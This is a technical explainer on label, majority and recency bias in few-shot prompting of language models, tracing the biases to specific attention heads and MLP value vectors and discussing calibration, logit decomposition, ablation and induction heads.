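# Attention heads and MLP components that produce label and recency bias in few-shot prediction

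## Few-shot prediction, its label biases, and how a model's answer splits into parts

Few-shot prediction, or in-context learning, is a way of using a language model as a classifier without training it for the task. The user writes a few inputs with their correct labels into the prompt, adds one input that has no label yet, and lets the model continue the text. Each input-label example is a demonstration, and the input at the end is the query. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, do not change. A prompt that sorts film reviews could look like this:

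```
Review: The plot never gets going. Sentiment: negative
Review: A warm and very funny film. Sentiment: positive
Review: I would happily watch it again. Sentiment:
```

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a probability of coming next. The classification is whichever label word, here "positive" or "negative", has the higher probability. The margin measures how far apart the two probabilities are. It is the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability minus the natural logarithm of the other label's, measured in nats. A margin of zero is a tie, a margin of 1 nat means the correct label is about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and a negative margin means the answer is wrong.

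The predicted label often depends too little on the review, because many models lean towards one label whatever the query. Researchers have traced some of this bias to individual attention heads and MLPs, the two kinds of building block inside a transformer, and have tried to remove it by switching those components off. Nearly all the evidence about these components comes from open models of up to 13 billion parameters, since the work needs access to the weights.

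### Three label biases

Label bias is a preference for some labels over others that does not depend on the query. Vanilla label bias, also called common token bias, is the part that is present without any demonstrations. For example, a model may predict "positive" too often because of the word itself. Majority label bias is a preference for the label that occurs most often among the demonstrations. Recency bias is a preference for the label of the last demonstrations. The film prompt above has one demonstration of each label, so majority label bias does not apply, but recency bias favours "positive".

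The names common token bias, majority label bias and recency bias come from experiments on GPT-3. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) prompted the 2.7-billion-parameter version with four demonstrations at a time from SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences split evenly between positive and negative. They tested ten sets of four, each in every possible order. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely above guessing, to 93.4%.

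To find out why, they counted how often the model predicted each label. The model heavily favoured whichever label was more common among the demonstrations. When two positive demonstrations were followed by two negative ones, it still heavily favoured "Negative". Three positives followed by one negative produced nearly 90% "Negative" predictions, so recency bias outweighed majority label bias in that arrangement. The model also favoured the answers of later demonstrations in a fact-completion task with four demonstrations. It gave the answer from each of the first two demonstrations about 8 percentage points too often, the answer from the third 14 points too often and the answer from the fourth 16 points too often.

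Evidence of bias from the label words themselves came from DBPedia, a balanced set of texts on 14 topics. GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist", and across the topics, how often it predicted a label correlated with how frequent the label's name was on the web (r = 0.67). Mean accuracy on DBPedia also fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues attributed such drops to the model repeating the label of the single demonstration.

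The combined effect of the biases was usually a simple shift in the model's probabilities, which is the most important observation for the search inside the model. For one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 put too much probability on "Positive" for nearly every input, but requiring 68% rather than 50% before answering "Positive" would have made it right 94% of the time. The model had separated the good reviews from the bad ones, and something had then added an offset toward "Positive".

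Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, sorted label biases by their source instead. Their scheme keeps vanilla label bias, folds the majority and recency effects into a single "context-label bias", and adds a new kind, "domain-label bias", which comes from the vocabulary of the task's texts. They showed it with GPT-J, an open model of 6 billion parameters, on a set of tweets for hate-speech detection. Given random English words in place of a tweet, GPT-J had no preference between "hate" and "neutral". Given random words drawn from the tweets, it put 0.95 on "hate" and 0.05 on "neutral". Their measure of the effect is half the summed difference between these two sets of label probabilities:

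$$\text{bias} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|P(y \mid \text{random English words}) - P(y \mid \text{random task words})\right|$$

On datasets where this number was large, GPT-J rarely beat random guessing, and on three of them GPT-3 models of up to 175 billion parameters did not improve with size. The finding also makes components harder to study, because a head or neuron that favours "hate" on every tweet in a dataset may have a fixed bias toward that label or may be responding to words that all the tweets share. Testing it on more tweets from the same dataset cannot distinguish the two possibilities.

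### How strong the biases are in recent models

The biases persist in models newer than GPT-3 and GPT-J, at least in those small enough to run on a single machine. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, gave models eight demonstrations that alternated between the two labels. On a balanced set of queries, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered "positive" 91% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B-Base 88%. Each prompt had four demonstrations of each label and ended on a "negative" one, so neither majority label bias nor recency bias can explain why the models answered "positive" so often.

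Guo and Yuan kept the same review sentences and changed only the label words, which greatly changed the predictions. With "strong" and "weak" as labels, the two models chose the first word 59% and 48% of the time; with "kind" and "cruel", they chose it 99% and 100% of the time. Across the five models they tested, three of which generate text by diffusion rather than from left to right, 45 combinations of model and word pair collapsed onto one label. In 33 of them, the model already favored the same label without demonstrations. This is vanilla label bias, but the older explanation, word frequency, does not account for it well here. Where one word of a pair was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other in ordinary text, the models favored the more frequent word in 7 of 14 cases, the rate expected by chance.

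In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) measured majority label bias in a practical setting, using Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether another model's answers to questions about videos were right. They held the answers fixed and varied the four demonstrations. With three "Yes" examples and one "No", the judge accepted 86.0% of the answers on one dataset, where human annotators accepted 56.5%, and 83.0% on another, where annotators accepted 63.5%. With one "Yes" and three "No", its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of the humans'. They interpret this as the judge already leaning towards "Yes", so that extra "Yes" examples add to the lean, while extra "No" examples have to cancel it first. The asymmetry is based on one set of demonstrations for each skew, and the "Yes"-heavy set also had a different mix of question types, so I trust the direction more than the exact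 sizes.

The extreme case is a prompt in which every demonstration has the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that all had the label that was wrong for the query. All six models scored 12% or less, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B answered 42% of the queries correctly when seven of the eight labels were wrong for the query, and none when all eight were. It is debatable whether this is bias, because eight identical labels are fair evidence that the task has only one answer, and a model that learns well from its prompt would pick that up.

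When the imbalance is milder, model size and further training seem to help. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, found that reliance on the majority label shrank with model size and with instruction tuning (training on examples of instructions and good responses). Large commercial models still show the bias. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) raised the share of positive demonstrations in prompts with medical images, and the share of positive diagnoses from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose with it, mostly in a nearly straight line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same on skin lesions, but it declined to answer too often on chest X-rays for those results to be counted. *AMEL* (2026) measured a loosely related effect in newer models, the drift of judgments towards the tone of earlier messages in a conversation. Nine of twelve models drifted significantly,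 though the effect was small for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, at 0.17 standard deviations.

The evidence for recency bias is more mixed. Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, had Mistral-7B sort online posts into harmless ones and illicit advertising. False alarms rose substantially when the "illicit" demonstrations came last and fell when the "benign" ones did. Random reshuffling mattered less as the prompt grew. The standard deviation of the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) across different orders fell from 0.048 with eight demonstrations to 0.006 with 64. Yet grouping the demonstrations by label still hurt accuracy with 32 or more demonstrations, probably because it put only one label near the query, where a random shuffle of a long prompt nearly always leaves a mixture.

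Averages can also hide the effect. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of small open models such as Qwen3-4B, found that reordering twelve demonstrations left the mean margin unchanged, even though the models' attention favoured the later ones. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy over random orders had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 3.6 percentage points in open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and 2.3 points in GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model. Choosing different demonstrations changed accuracy only slightly more than reordering them. These figures are much smaller than the 39-point range in GPT-3, but that range compares the best and worst orders of only four demonstrations.

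In multiple-choice tests, models show a related bias toward certain option letters. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put every correct answer at A, then at B, C and D, and compared the scores. With five demonstrations, the gap between the best and worst letter was 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. When the demonstrations reasoned step by step before answering, the gap fell to 5.5 points for Qwen3-1.7B but rose to 8.1 for GPT-5.2. Models trained to reason at length showed almost none of this bias. The following chapters therefore describe components in the class of models, and for the kind of immediate one-word answer, where label bias is worst.

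### What heads and MLPs add to the residual stream

A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and one MLP (also called a feed-forward layer). Neither replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on, so at every token position there is a running total, the residual stream. If $x^{(0)}$ is the starting vector, and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $l$ add, then after $L$ layers the total is

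$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}\right).$$

In classification, the model predicts the label from the last position, right after the final "Sentiment:", so only that position matters in the end.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions, so anything the model takes from the demonstrations must pass through them. In the notation of Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, a method for finding and masking biased components, each head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Its output at the last position $N$ is

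$$h = \sum_{i \le N} \alpha_i \, x_i W_V W_O, \qquad \alpha_i = \operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{(x_N W_Q)\cdot(x_i W_K)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$ as it enters the layer, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the size of the head's internal vectors. The weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and sum to one. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ set these weights, which determine how much the head attends to each position, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it writes from those positions. A recency bias can arise from the attention weights alone. If a head puts most of its weight on the last demonstration's label and writes whatever label it finds there, it pushes the model's answer toward that label. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed it, are plausible candidates for this behavior.

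An MLP works on one position at a time and has no view of the others. Its output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\operatorname{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i).$$

Each term in the sum is one neuron's contribution. The vector $k_i$ determines which inputs activate the neuron, the function $f$ turns the match into an activation $m_i$, and the neuron adds its MLP value vector $v_i$ scaled by $m_i$. Llama models compute the activation with an extra multiplicative gate, but the sum has the same form. Since $v_i$ is fixed, a neuron whose activation is about the same for every query adds about the same vector each time. If that vector favours "positive", it produces the kind of offset that Zhao and colleagues observed in model outputs.

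### Splitting a label score into direct contributions

To turn the final vector into scores, the model normalises it and multiplies it by the output embedding, a matrix $U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The score of a token is its logit. Multiplication by $U$ respects addition, so the product of a sum is the sum of the products. Normalisation does not, because it divides by a number that depends on the whole vector. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums*, get round this by running the model once and then treating the divisor as a known constant. Write $z_j$ for everything added to the residual stream at the last position: the starting vector, every head and every MLP. The models they studied divide by the root mean square (RMS) and then multiply each entry by a learned factor $\gamma$. With $u_y$ for the row of $U$ that belongs to label $y$,

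$$\operatorname{logit}_y = \sum_j u_y \cdot (z_j \odot \hat\gamma), \qquad \hat\gamma = \frac{\gamma}{\operatorname{RMS}\!\left(\sum_j z_j\right)},$$

where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. This is an identity, with no approximation in it. Each term is the direct contribution of one component to the score of label $y$. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, there are 1,057 terms, and each MLP term splits further into one for every value vector.

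The margin splits in the same way. Each probability is the exponential of a logit divided by a common sum, which cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. The margin is therefore the difference between two logits, so every component adds or subtracts a definite number of nats.

Label logits are the scores for the label words obtained by multiplying a component's output by the output embedding. Zhou and colleagues calculate them for a value vector on its own, without the final normalisation. The result indicates which label the vector favours. The neuron's contribution on a given prompt also depends on its activation, and a vector that strongly favours one label may belong to a neuron that is almost always inactive.

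### An invented example

The query in the film prompt at the start, "I would happily watch it again", is positive. Suppose that only three components affect the difference between the labels for this prompt. One head attends to the query sentence and adds 0.6 nats for the correct label. Another copies the label of the last demonstration and adds 1.0 nat for it. An MLP adds 0.2 nats for "positive" on every prompt.

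| Direct contribution to the margin (nats) | Last demonstration "positive" | Last demonstration "negative" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Head that reads the sentence | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Head that copies the last label | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| MLP offset | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Margin | +1.8 | −0.2 |

With the two demonstrations in their original order, the model gives "positive" a probability of 86%, counting only the two labels. Swapping the demonstrations lowers this to 45%, so the answer becomes "negative". The review is the same in both orders, and the head that reads it performs its function in both.

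For a review whose correct label is "negative", the margin is 0.6 − 1.0 − 0.2 = −0.6 when the last demonstration is positive, which gives a wrong answer, and 0.6 + 1.0 − 0.2 = +1.4 when the last demonstration is negative, which gives a right one. This toy model therefore always repeats the last label. Although one of its heads is right every time, the model scores 50% on a balanced test set in either order.

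### What ablation adds

A component's direct contribution includes only what it adds directly to the final scores. A head in layer 10 also changes the input of every later layer, and those layers may build on its output or counteract it. Ablation includes these indirect effects. The experimenter sets the component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, runs the later layers on the altered residual stream, and measures the margin again.

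A head's direct contribution and the effect of ablating it can differ widely. Suppose the toy model has a spare head in a later layer that writes nothing while the copying head is active, but copies the last label with a strength of 0.7 nats when the copying head is ablated. The copying head's direct contribution is still −1.0 in the swapped prompt, yet ablating it raises the margin by only 0.3. A head can also write nothing about the labels and still have a large effect when ablated, because a later head depends on its output.

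In Pythia-1B, an open model with 128 heads, Liu identified the heads with the largest direct contributions to the wrong label when all eight demonstrations had that label. Setting these heads' outputs to zero left the right answer's probability near zero and lowered accuracy on balanced prompts. Activation patching was more effective. Liu recorded the outputs of four heads on a matched control prompt and inserted them into the failing run, which restored 87.6% of the lost probability.

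The choice between zero and the average matters especially for label bias. The MLP offset in the example is the same for every query, so replacing it with its average changes nothing, and an experimenter who used only mean ablation would conclude that the MLP has no effect. Setting the offset to zero removes it, but also gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training.

### Correcting the output instead

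Calibration leaves the internals alone and corrects the output probabilities. Zhao and colleagues estimate the lean by replacing the query with a text that has no content, such as "N/A". With one two-demonstration sentiment prompt, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as 61.8% "Positive", where an unbiased model would give 50%. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the one it gets for the empty input. With $C$ for the demonstrations and $x$ for the query, the answer is

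$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{P(y \mid \text{N/A}, C)}.$$

In practice they average the denominator over three empty inputs. With two labels, the division amounts to subtracting the bias from the margin, and for that GPT-3 prompt the bias is about 0.48 nats towards "Positive". In the invented example, the sentence-reading head contributes nothing when the input is "N/A", so the margin is just the bias towards "positive", which is 1.2 nats in the original order and −0.8 in the swapped one. Subtracting this bias leaves a margin of +0.6 in both orders, which is the review's contribution.

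Contextual calibration raised accuracy on GPT-3 and GPT-2 by up to 30 percentage points. But it works only to the extent that the biased components respond to "N/A" as they do to a real query, and often they don't. It repaired 16 of the 45 collapsed cases that Guo and Yuan tested. Batch calibration, which subtracts the average lean over the test queries themselves, restored an even balance in all 45 and accuracy in 36. In the other nine, no information about the query remained once the offset was removed.

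Like contextual calibration, Fei and colleagues' domain-context calibration divides the model's label probabilities by an estimate of its label bias, but it makes that estimate using random words from the task's texts. For GPT-J on three tweet datasets with eight demonstrations, it raised the F1 score from 50.8 to 64.2, while contextual calibration lowered it to 48.4. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) groups the model's output probabilities on unlabelled examples into clusters, matches each cluster to a label, and classifies a query by the cluster it falls into.

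All such corrections assume that a shift toward a label caused by the demonstrations is an error. This is true when the demonstrations are drawn at random. But when the user picks them for their similarity to the query, their labels carry information about the answer, and *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) warns that subtracting the estimated bias can then lower accuracy.

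## MLP vectors and other components that favour one label whatever the input

Calibration measures a model's label bias at the output but does not identify which components produce it. The MLPs are the natural place to look first for the source of vanilla label bias, because this bias is present before the model has seen any demonstrations and MLP value vectors are fixed after training. A vector that favours "positive" therefore favours it in every prompt. Many attention heads also favour the same label for every query.

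### Adding up the value vectors of Llama-2-7B

Zhou and colleagues looked for the source of vanilla label bias in the weights of Llama-2-7B. They multiplied each MLP value vector by the output embedding, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For each label word, they kept the vectors that ranked the word among their ten highest-scoring tokens, and added up the scores that those vectors gave it. With $v_i$ for a value vector, $u_y$ for the row of the output embedding that belongs to label $y$, and $T_y$ for the set of vectors kept for that label, the sum is

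$$S_y = \sum_{i \in T_y} u_y \cdot v_i.$$

The top-ten rule is strict. Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 11,008 value vectors in each of its 32 layers, or about 352,000 vectors in all. If the rankings were random, only about 110 of these vectors would qualify for each label word.

They then ran the model on the SST-2 film reviews without demonstrations, using each of three pairs of label words, and counted its predictions. "Positive" had a higher sum than "negative", and the model predicted it more often. Both gaps were wider for "good" and "bad". For "satisfied" and "disappointed", the negative word was ahead on both measures, which rules out the simple explanation that the model favours the positive label whatever the words.

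Three pairs in one model are still very few. If the sums were unrelated to the predictions, they would point in the right direction for all three by chance one time in eight. The sums and the predictions could also share a cause, such as some property of a word's row in the output embedding, without one producing the other.

A larger problem is that the sum ignores how strongly each neuron fires. Leaving aside the final normalisation, what the MLPs directly add to the score of label $a$ over label $b$ on a query $x$ is

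$$D(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\,(u_a - u_b)\cdot v_i,$$

where $m_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$. The sum $S_y$ in effect sets the activation to 1 for the vectors it keeps and to 0 for all others. Real activations range from almost nothing to large values, and in Llama models they can be negative. A neuron whose vector strongly favours "positive" then lowers the score of "positive" whenever its activation is negative. The top-ten rule also drops several hundred thousand vectors with modest label scores, which could together outweigh the few that remain.

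The sum $S_y$ depends only on the weights and the label word, so it cannot explain changes in the model's behaviour when only the prompt template changes. With four demonstrations and the same label words, Chang and colleagues raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on SST-2 from 50.6% to 72.7% by adding a single space to the template.

Switching off MLP vectors provides better evidence that some of them cause bias. When Zhou and colleagues masked only the MLP vectors that their UniBias method selects, accuracy on SST-2 rose from 87.2% to 94.2%, with one demonstration per label. This does not validate the sums, because UniBias also uses the steadiness of a neuron's activation to select vectors, and these prompts contained demonstrations. But on four of the twelve datasets, including AGNews (news topics) and ARC (science questions), masking MLP vectors changed accuracy by at most 0.12 percentage points.

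On ARC, where the labels are the option letters A to D, the same model had two separate sources of bias. Without demonstrations, it had a vanilla label bias towards "A". One attention head also favoured whichever option came first, regardless of which was correct, even after the options were reordered. Since "A" is normally the first option, the two effects add up.

### Components that give every query the same label

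Chang and colleagues measured the running model, so their results include the activations that the sums leave out. They treated each head and each MLP as a classifier that predicts the label to which it makes the largest direct contribution. They called a component label-biased if it predicted the same label for all 2,000 test examples, which were balanced across the labels. Each prompt had three or four demonstrations, one or two per label, and the last two always had different labels, so neither a majority label nor a run of one label at the end can explain the result.

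Every model had label-biased components on every task. Averaged over eight tasks, they made up 29.1% of the components in Llama-2-7B (about 300 of 1,057), 26.4% in Llama-2-13B, 22.8% in Mistral-Instruct-7B and 29.7% in Llama-3-8B. The share varied a lot by task. In Llama-2-7B, it was 44.2% on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and 11.5% on the easy questions from ARC. The two tasks with four labels had the lowest shares in the three Llama models. A component's prediction has more chances to change when there are four labels, so the shares for two-label and four-label tasks are not directly comparable.

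They then tested whether the demonstrations could change a biased component's prediction. For two-label tasks, they took the component most biased towards each label and used prompts whose demonstrations were balanced, all negative or all positive, with five sets of each. Both components predicted their favoured label on every test example, even when every demonstration had the opposite label, as one would expect of components that produce vanilla label bias. But these were the two most extreme components, and the predictions of the other 300 or so might change with the demonstrations.

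An attention head, like an MLP, can favour one label whatever the input. If a head attends to the same token on every query, such as the first token of the prompt, it copies nearly the same vector each time. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* found that many heads in Qwen3-4B put their unused attention on the first position, and that what they copy from there affects the answer. Whether this explains the label-biased heads that Chang and colleagues counted is an open question. The starting vector at the last position must favour the same label for every query, because it is the embedding of the prompt's final token, usually a colon.

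The term "label-biased" can suggest that a component carries no information about the query, which doesn't follow. Suppose that a head adds 0.3 nats for "positive" on good reviews and 0.1 on bad ones. It predicts "positive" every time, yet its output still helps the model to tell the reviews apart. For two labels $a$ and $b$, a component's contribution to the score of $a$ over $b$ splits into two parts,

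$$g_j(x) = b_j + s_j(x).$$

Here $b_j$ is the component's average contribution over a balanced set of queries, and $s_j(x)$ is the part that changes with the query. For this head, $b_j$ is 0.2 nats and $s_j$ is +0.1 or −0.1. A component counts as label-biased if the constant part is larger in magnitude than the varying part on every query. Setting the head's output to zero would remove the useful varying part along with the constant part.

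### Why a constant offset need not bias the model

The model's answer depends on the sum of all components' contributions, so its overall bias is the sum of the constants, $\sum_j b_j$. If one MLP adds 0.5 nats for "positive" on every query and another adds 0.5 nats for "negative", both are label-biased, but their biases cancel in the model's output. Training does not directly discourage this, because the loss depends only on the final probabilities. Adding a fixed vector to one MLP's output and subtracting it from another's leaves the total unchanged, apart from the effect on the layers in between.

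Chang and colleagues' results suggest that a lot of this bias cancels out. The table compares the share of label-biased components with the whole model's accuracy, both averaged over 15 prompts per task.

| Model | Label-biased components, all tasks | Accuracy, all tasks | Label-biased components, SST-2 | Accuracy, SST-2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 29.1% | 61.2% | 37.8% | 75.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 26.4% | 69.7% | 32.6% | 89.0% |
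| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 22.8% | 75.0% | 31.9% | 90.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7% | 76.3% | 38.3% | 91.4% |

Llama-3-8B has the largest share of label-biased components and the highest accuracy. On SST-2, its share is almost the same as Llama-2-7B's, but its accuracy is 16 points higher. Its 91.4% accuracy on a balanced test set also limits how biased it can be. Even if every error favoured the same label, the model would choose that label 58.6% of the time.

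Some offsets would cancel by chance. If 300 components each had a constant offset of 0.02 nats and all favoured the same label, they would shift the margin by 6 nats. If the direction of each were random, the typical total would be about 0.02 × √300, or 0.35 nats, which is still enough to change the answer when the margin is small. A model with many label-biased components may therefore have a strong overall bias, a weak one or none.

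Removing a component that favours one label can make a model more biased, because other components may have been offsetting it. If one MLP adds 0.5 nats for "positive" and another adds 0.4 for "negative", the net bias is only 0.1, and masking the first MLP leaves a bias of 0.4 towards "negative". Recency bias in Qwen3-4B is a real example. Some heads favour the last label, others write against it, and ablating the second group makes the model follow the last label. A component that always favours one label is therefore worth testing, but only an intervention can show whether the model would be less biased without it.

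### Labels that are common in pretraining text

The oldest explanation for vanilla label bias, suggested by the GPT-3 experiments, is that a model favours words that appeared often in its training data. Zhao, Yang and Chen (2025) applied this explanation to emotion labels in *Debiasing the Fine-Grained Classification Task in LLMs with Bias-Aware PEFT*. They tested Gemma2-9b-it, an instruction-tuned model with 9 billion parameters, without demonstrations on tweets annotated with any of 11 emotions. The model gave higher scores to "anger" and "joy" than to "pessimism" and "anticipation". They attributed this to "anger" and "joy" being more common in the pretraining text.

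For each emotion, they averaged the scores separately over tweets that expressed it and tweets that did not. A second problem was that the averages for "anticipation" and "trust" were nearly the same in both groups, so the scores barely indicated whether these emotions were present. Calibration can correct such a label's low average score, but it cannot make the score depend on whether the emotion is present. Both problems largely disappeared when the labels were "positive" and "negative".

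To see where the preference arises, they multiplied the residual stream by the output embedding after each layer from the 20th to the 37th of the model's 42. The common labels were already ahead in the middle layers, and their lead grew with depth. Every layer contains both attention heads and an MLP, so we can't tell from this which is responsible. They also inserted attention outputs from a text that ended in a wrong label into a run that ended in the right one. This changed the model's output most at layer 22. They did not run this test on MLPs, so the study does not show that MLPs produce the preference for common labels.

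Word frequency also seems unlikely to be the cause, since it predicted the favoured label no better than chance in Guo and Yuan's experiments. They measured the preference in two independent ways, both without demonstrations, and the measures agreed with each other better than with the frequencies. They concluded that the preference is internal to the model and does not simply reflect the training text. Their results also differ on where the preference arises. In Llama-3 and the diffusion model iLLaDA, the separation between the two labels stayed near zero through the middle layers and appeared only in the last few, peaking between layers 29 and 32.

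Some MLP neurons respond to word frequency in general. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia-410M, a small open model, with how often each token occurs in a text corpus. The probabilities were closer to these frequencies when the model was less certain. In the final MLP layer, the study identified "token frequency neurons", which move the output towards or away from the frequencies. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) adds that the preference for common tokens corresponds to a direction in the output embedding that is spread over many coordinates, and that no single neuron contains the preference. A frequency neuron strengthens or weakens the preference by writing along that direction.

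Neither study examined how a model chooses between two label words in a few-shot prompt. If these neurons do affect that choice, the offset they produce should be largest on queries where the model is least certain. Subtracting the same amount for every query would then correct too little on those queries and too much on the ones where the model is more certain.

### Labels that are common in the prompt

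A model can also favour a label because many of the demonstrations carry it, which is called majority label bias. A fixed value vector cannot produce this bias alone, because some component has to detect the labels in the prompt. MLPs could still contribute, because earlier attention heads bring information about the demonstrations to the last position, where it can change the activations of MLP neurons.

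*A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, by Andrew Gao and William Gao, assigns this role to the last MLPs. They split Qwen3-4B's margin into direct contributions on prompts with twelve demonstrations and arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". They then replaced the query with one from the other class, which made the other label correct, and measured how each contribution changed. Positive numbers in the table favour the label that was correct for the original query, and the last column is the sum of the first two.

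| Direct contribution (nats) | Original query | Change | Replaced query |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention, layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 | −0.46 |
| Attention, layers 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Late MLPs | −0.11 | +0.25 | +0.14 |
| Whole model | +0.68 | −1.33 | −0.65 |

The attention heads follow the query, while the late MLPs move the other way. Gao and Gao describe the late MLPs as a prior towards the label seen most often, which opposes a change of answer. The numbers clearly support the opposition but not the claim about frequency, because each of these prompts had six demonstrations of each label.

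The late MLPs took 0.11 nats from the correct label before the query changed and 0.14 from the new correct label afterwards, so they seem to reduce the model's confidence in whichever answer the attention heads support. An MLP that always favoured "foo" would contribute the same amount before and after the change, and its entry in the "Change" column would be zero. The late MLPs could still have a fixed preference, because if each label is correct on half of the prompts, a constant push towards one of them averages out. A test for majority label bias would have to vary the counts, for example with eight demonstrations of one label and four of the other, and check whether the late MLPs' contribution changes with them.

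An intervention in the same study gives weaker evidence for this opposition. Inserting the outputs of two query-reading heads from the run with the replaced query lowered the margin by 0.53 nats. The drop was 0.66 nats when the late MLPs' outputs were held at their original values, so that they could not respond to the change. The 95% intervals overlap (0.39 to 0.68 and 0.50 to 0.83).

The late MLPs also help pass the answer on. On prompts with six demonstrations, Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of twenty label-copying heads with those from a run with a sentence of the other class, which lowered the margin by 1.08 nats. The drop was 0.81 nats when they held the inputs to the late attention heads at their original values, and 0.39 when they held the inputs to the late MLPs as well. So roughly 40% of these heads' contribution reached the answer through the late MLPs.

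*When Context Misleads* (2026) used prompts whose demonstrations pointed to a wrong answer and searched the same base model for MLP neurons that directly favoured that answer and became more active when the demonstrations were present. The best candidates were mostly in layers 33 to 35 of 36. On 209 groups of prompts not used in the search, resetting these neurons to their activations without demonstrations shifted the margin back towards the true answer. Some neurons in the last MLPs therefore promote the answer the demonstrations suggest, while the layers as a whole can push against the answer that the attention heads favour. Switching off an entire late MLP would remove both effects, which is a reason to work with single value vectors.

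## Attention heads that copy labels from the examples

Since only attention heads move information between positions, majority label bias and recency bias must begin in them. The obvious candidates are heads that attend to the demonstrations and copy a label.

### How an induction head works

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how induction heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current pattern. The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. On the film prompt, which ends in "Sentiment:", they would work as follows.

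1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer attends to what came just before and records it in the residual stream. The positions of the labels "negative" and "positive" now carry the information that "Sentiment:" preceded them.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the end of the prompt with these records. "Sentiment:" matches the records at the two label positions, so the head attends to them.
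3. The head writes the tokens it attends to into the residual stream at the last position, in a form that raises their logits.

A head that matched only the colon would also find the first word of every review, because "Review:" ends in a colon too. Olsson and colleagues' definition allows a match on several recent tokens, which singles out the labels. To identify induction heads, they repeated a sequence of random tokens and looked for heads that attended to the right earlier token and raised its logit. Because the tokens were random, a head could not do this by memorising common phrases.

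"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers over the course of training. In small models, disabling induction heads greatly reduced how much the model gained from context. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. Induction heads appeared early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. The paper measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is not the same as few-shot accuracy.

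### From exact matches to matches of meaning

Exact matching finds the labels in the film prompt but doesn't distinguish between them. "Sentiment:" precedes both "negative" and "positive", so both match equally well and the head copies them with equal strength, whatever the review says. With three positive demonstrations and one negative one, it would copy "positive" three times as strongly. Such a head gives the model the possible answers, but any difference in how strongly it copies them is bias, because it doesn't depend on the review.

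A useful head has to compare the query with the demonstrations by meaning. Olsson and colleagues proposed "fuzzy" induction, in which the earlier pattern only has to resemble the current one. For classification, this requires each label position to hold information about the text before it. *Label Words Are Anchors* (Wang et al., 2023) found that label words gather this information in the early layers, and that the last position extracts it from them in the later layers.

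In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) tested the stages of this process in Llama 3 and Falcon models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The model first encodes each text at the token just before its label, usually a colon. Attention heads then copy that encoding to the label position, where it combines with the label itself. They do this almost equally for right and wrong labels. Finally, heads at the end of the prompt attend to label positions whose encodings resemble the query's and copy the information stored there.

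The last stage is much less selective than this description suggests. In Llama 3 70B, more than half of the heads that attended strongly to the demonstrations' labels did not single out the labels of the correct class. Cho, Kato and colleagues infer from these attention patterns that the unselective heads cause majority label bias, because they copy each label about as often as it occurs. When they cut all attention from the label positions to the last position in Llama 3 8B, accuracy with four demonstrations fell from 68.6% to 58.3%. Accuracy without demonstrations was 50.7%, so direct copying from labels accounts for a little over half of the accuracy that the demonstrations add.

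*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* attributes the first stage to about twenty heads in the middle layers, which write the class of each demonstration's text at its label position. It attributes the second to about ninety heads in the upper layers, which compare the query's class with those written classes and copy the labels where the classes match. The upper-layer heads are in effect induction heads that match on class.

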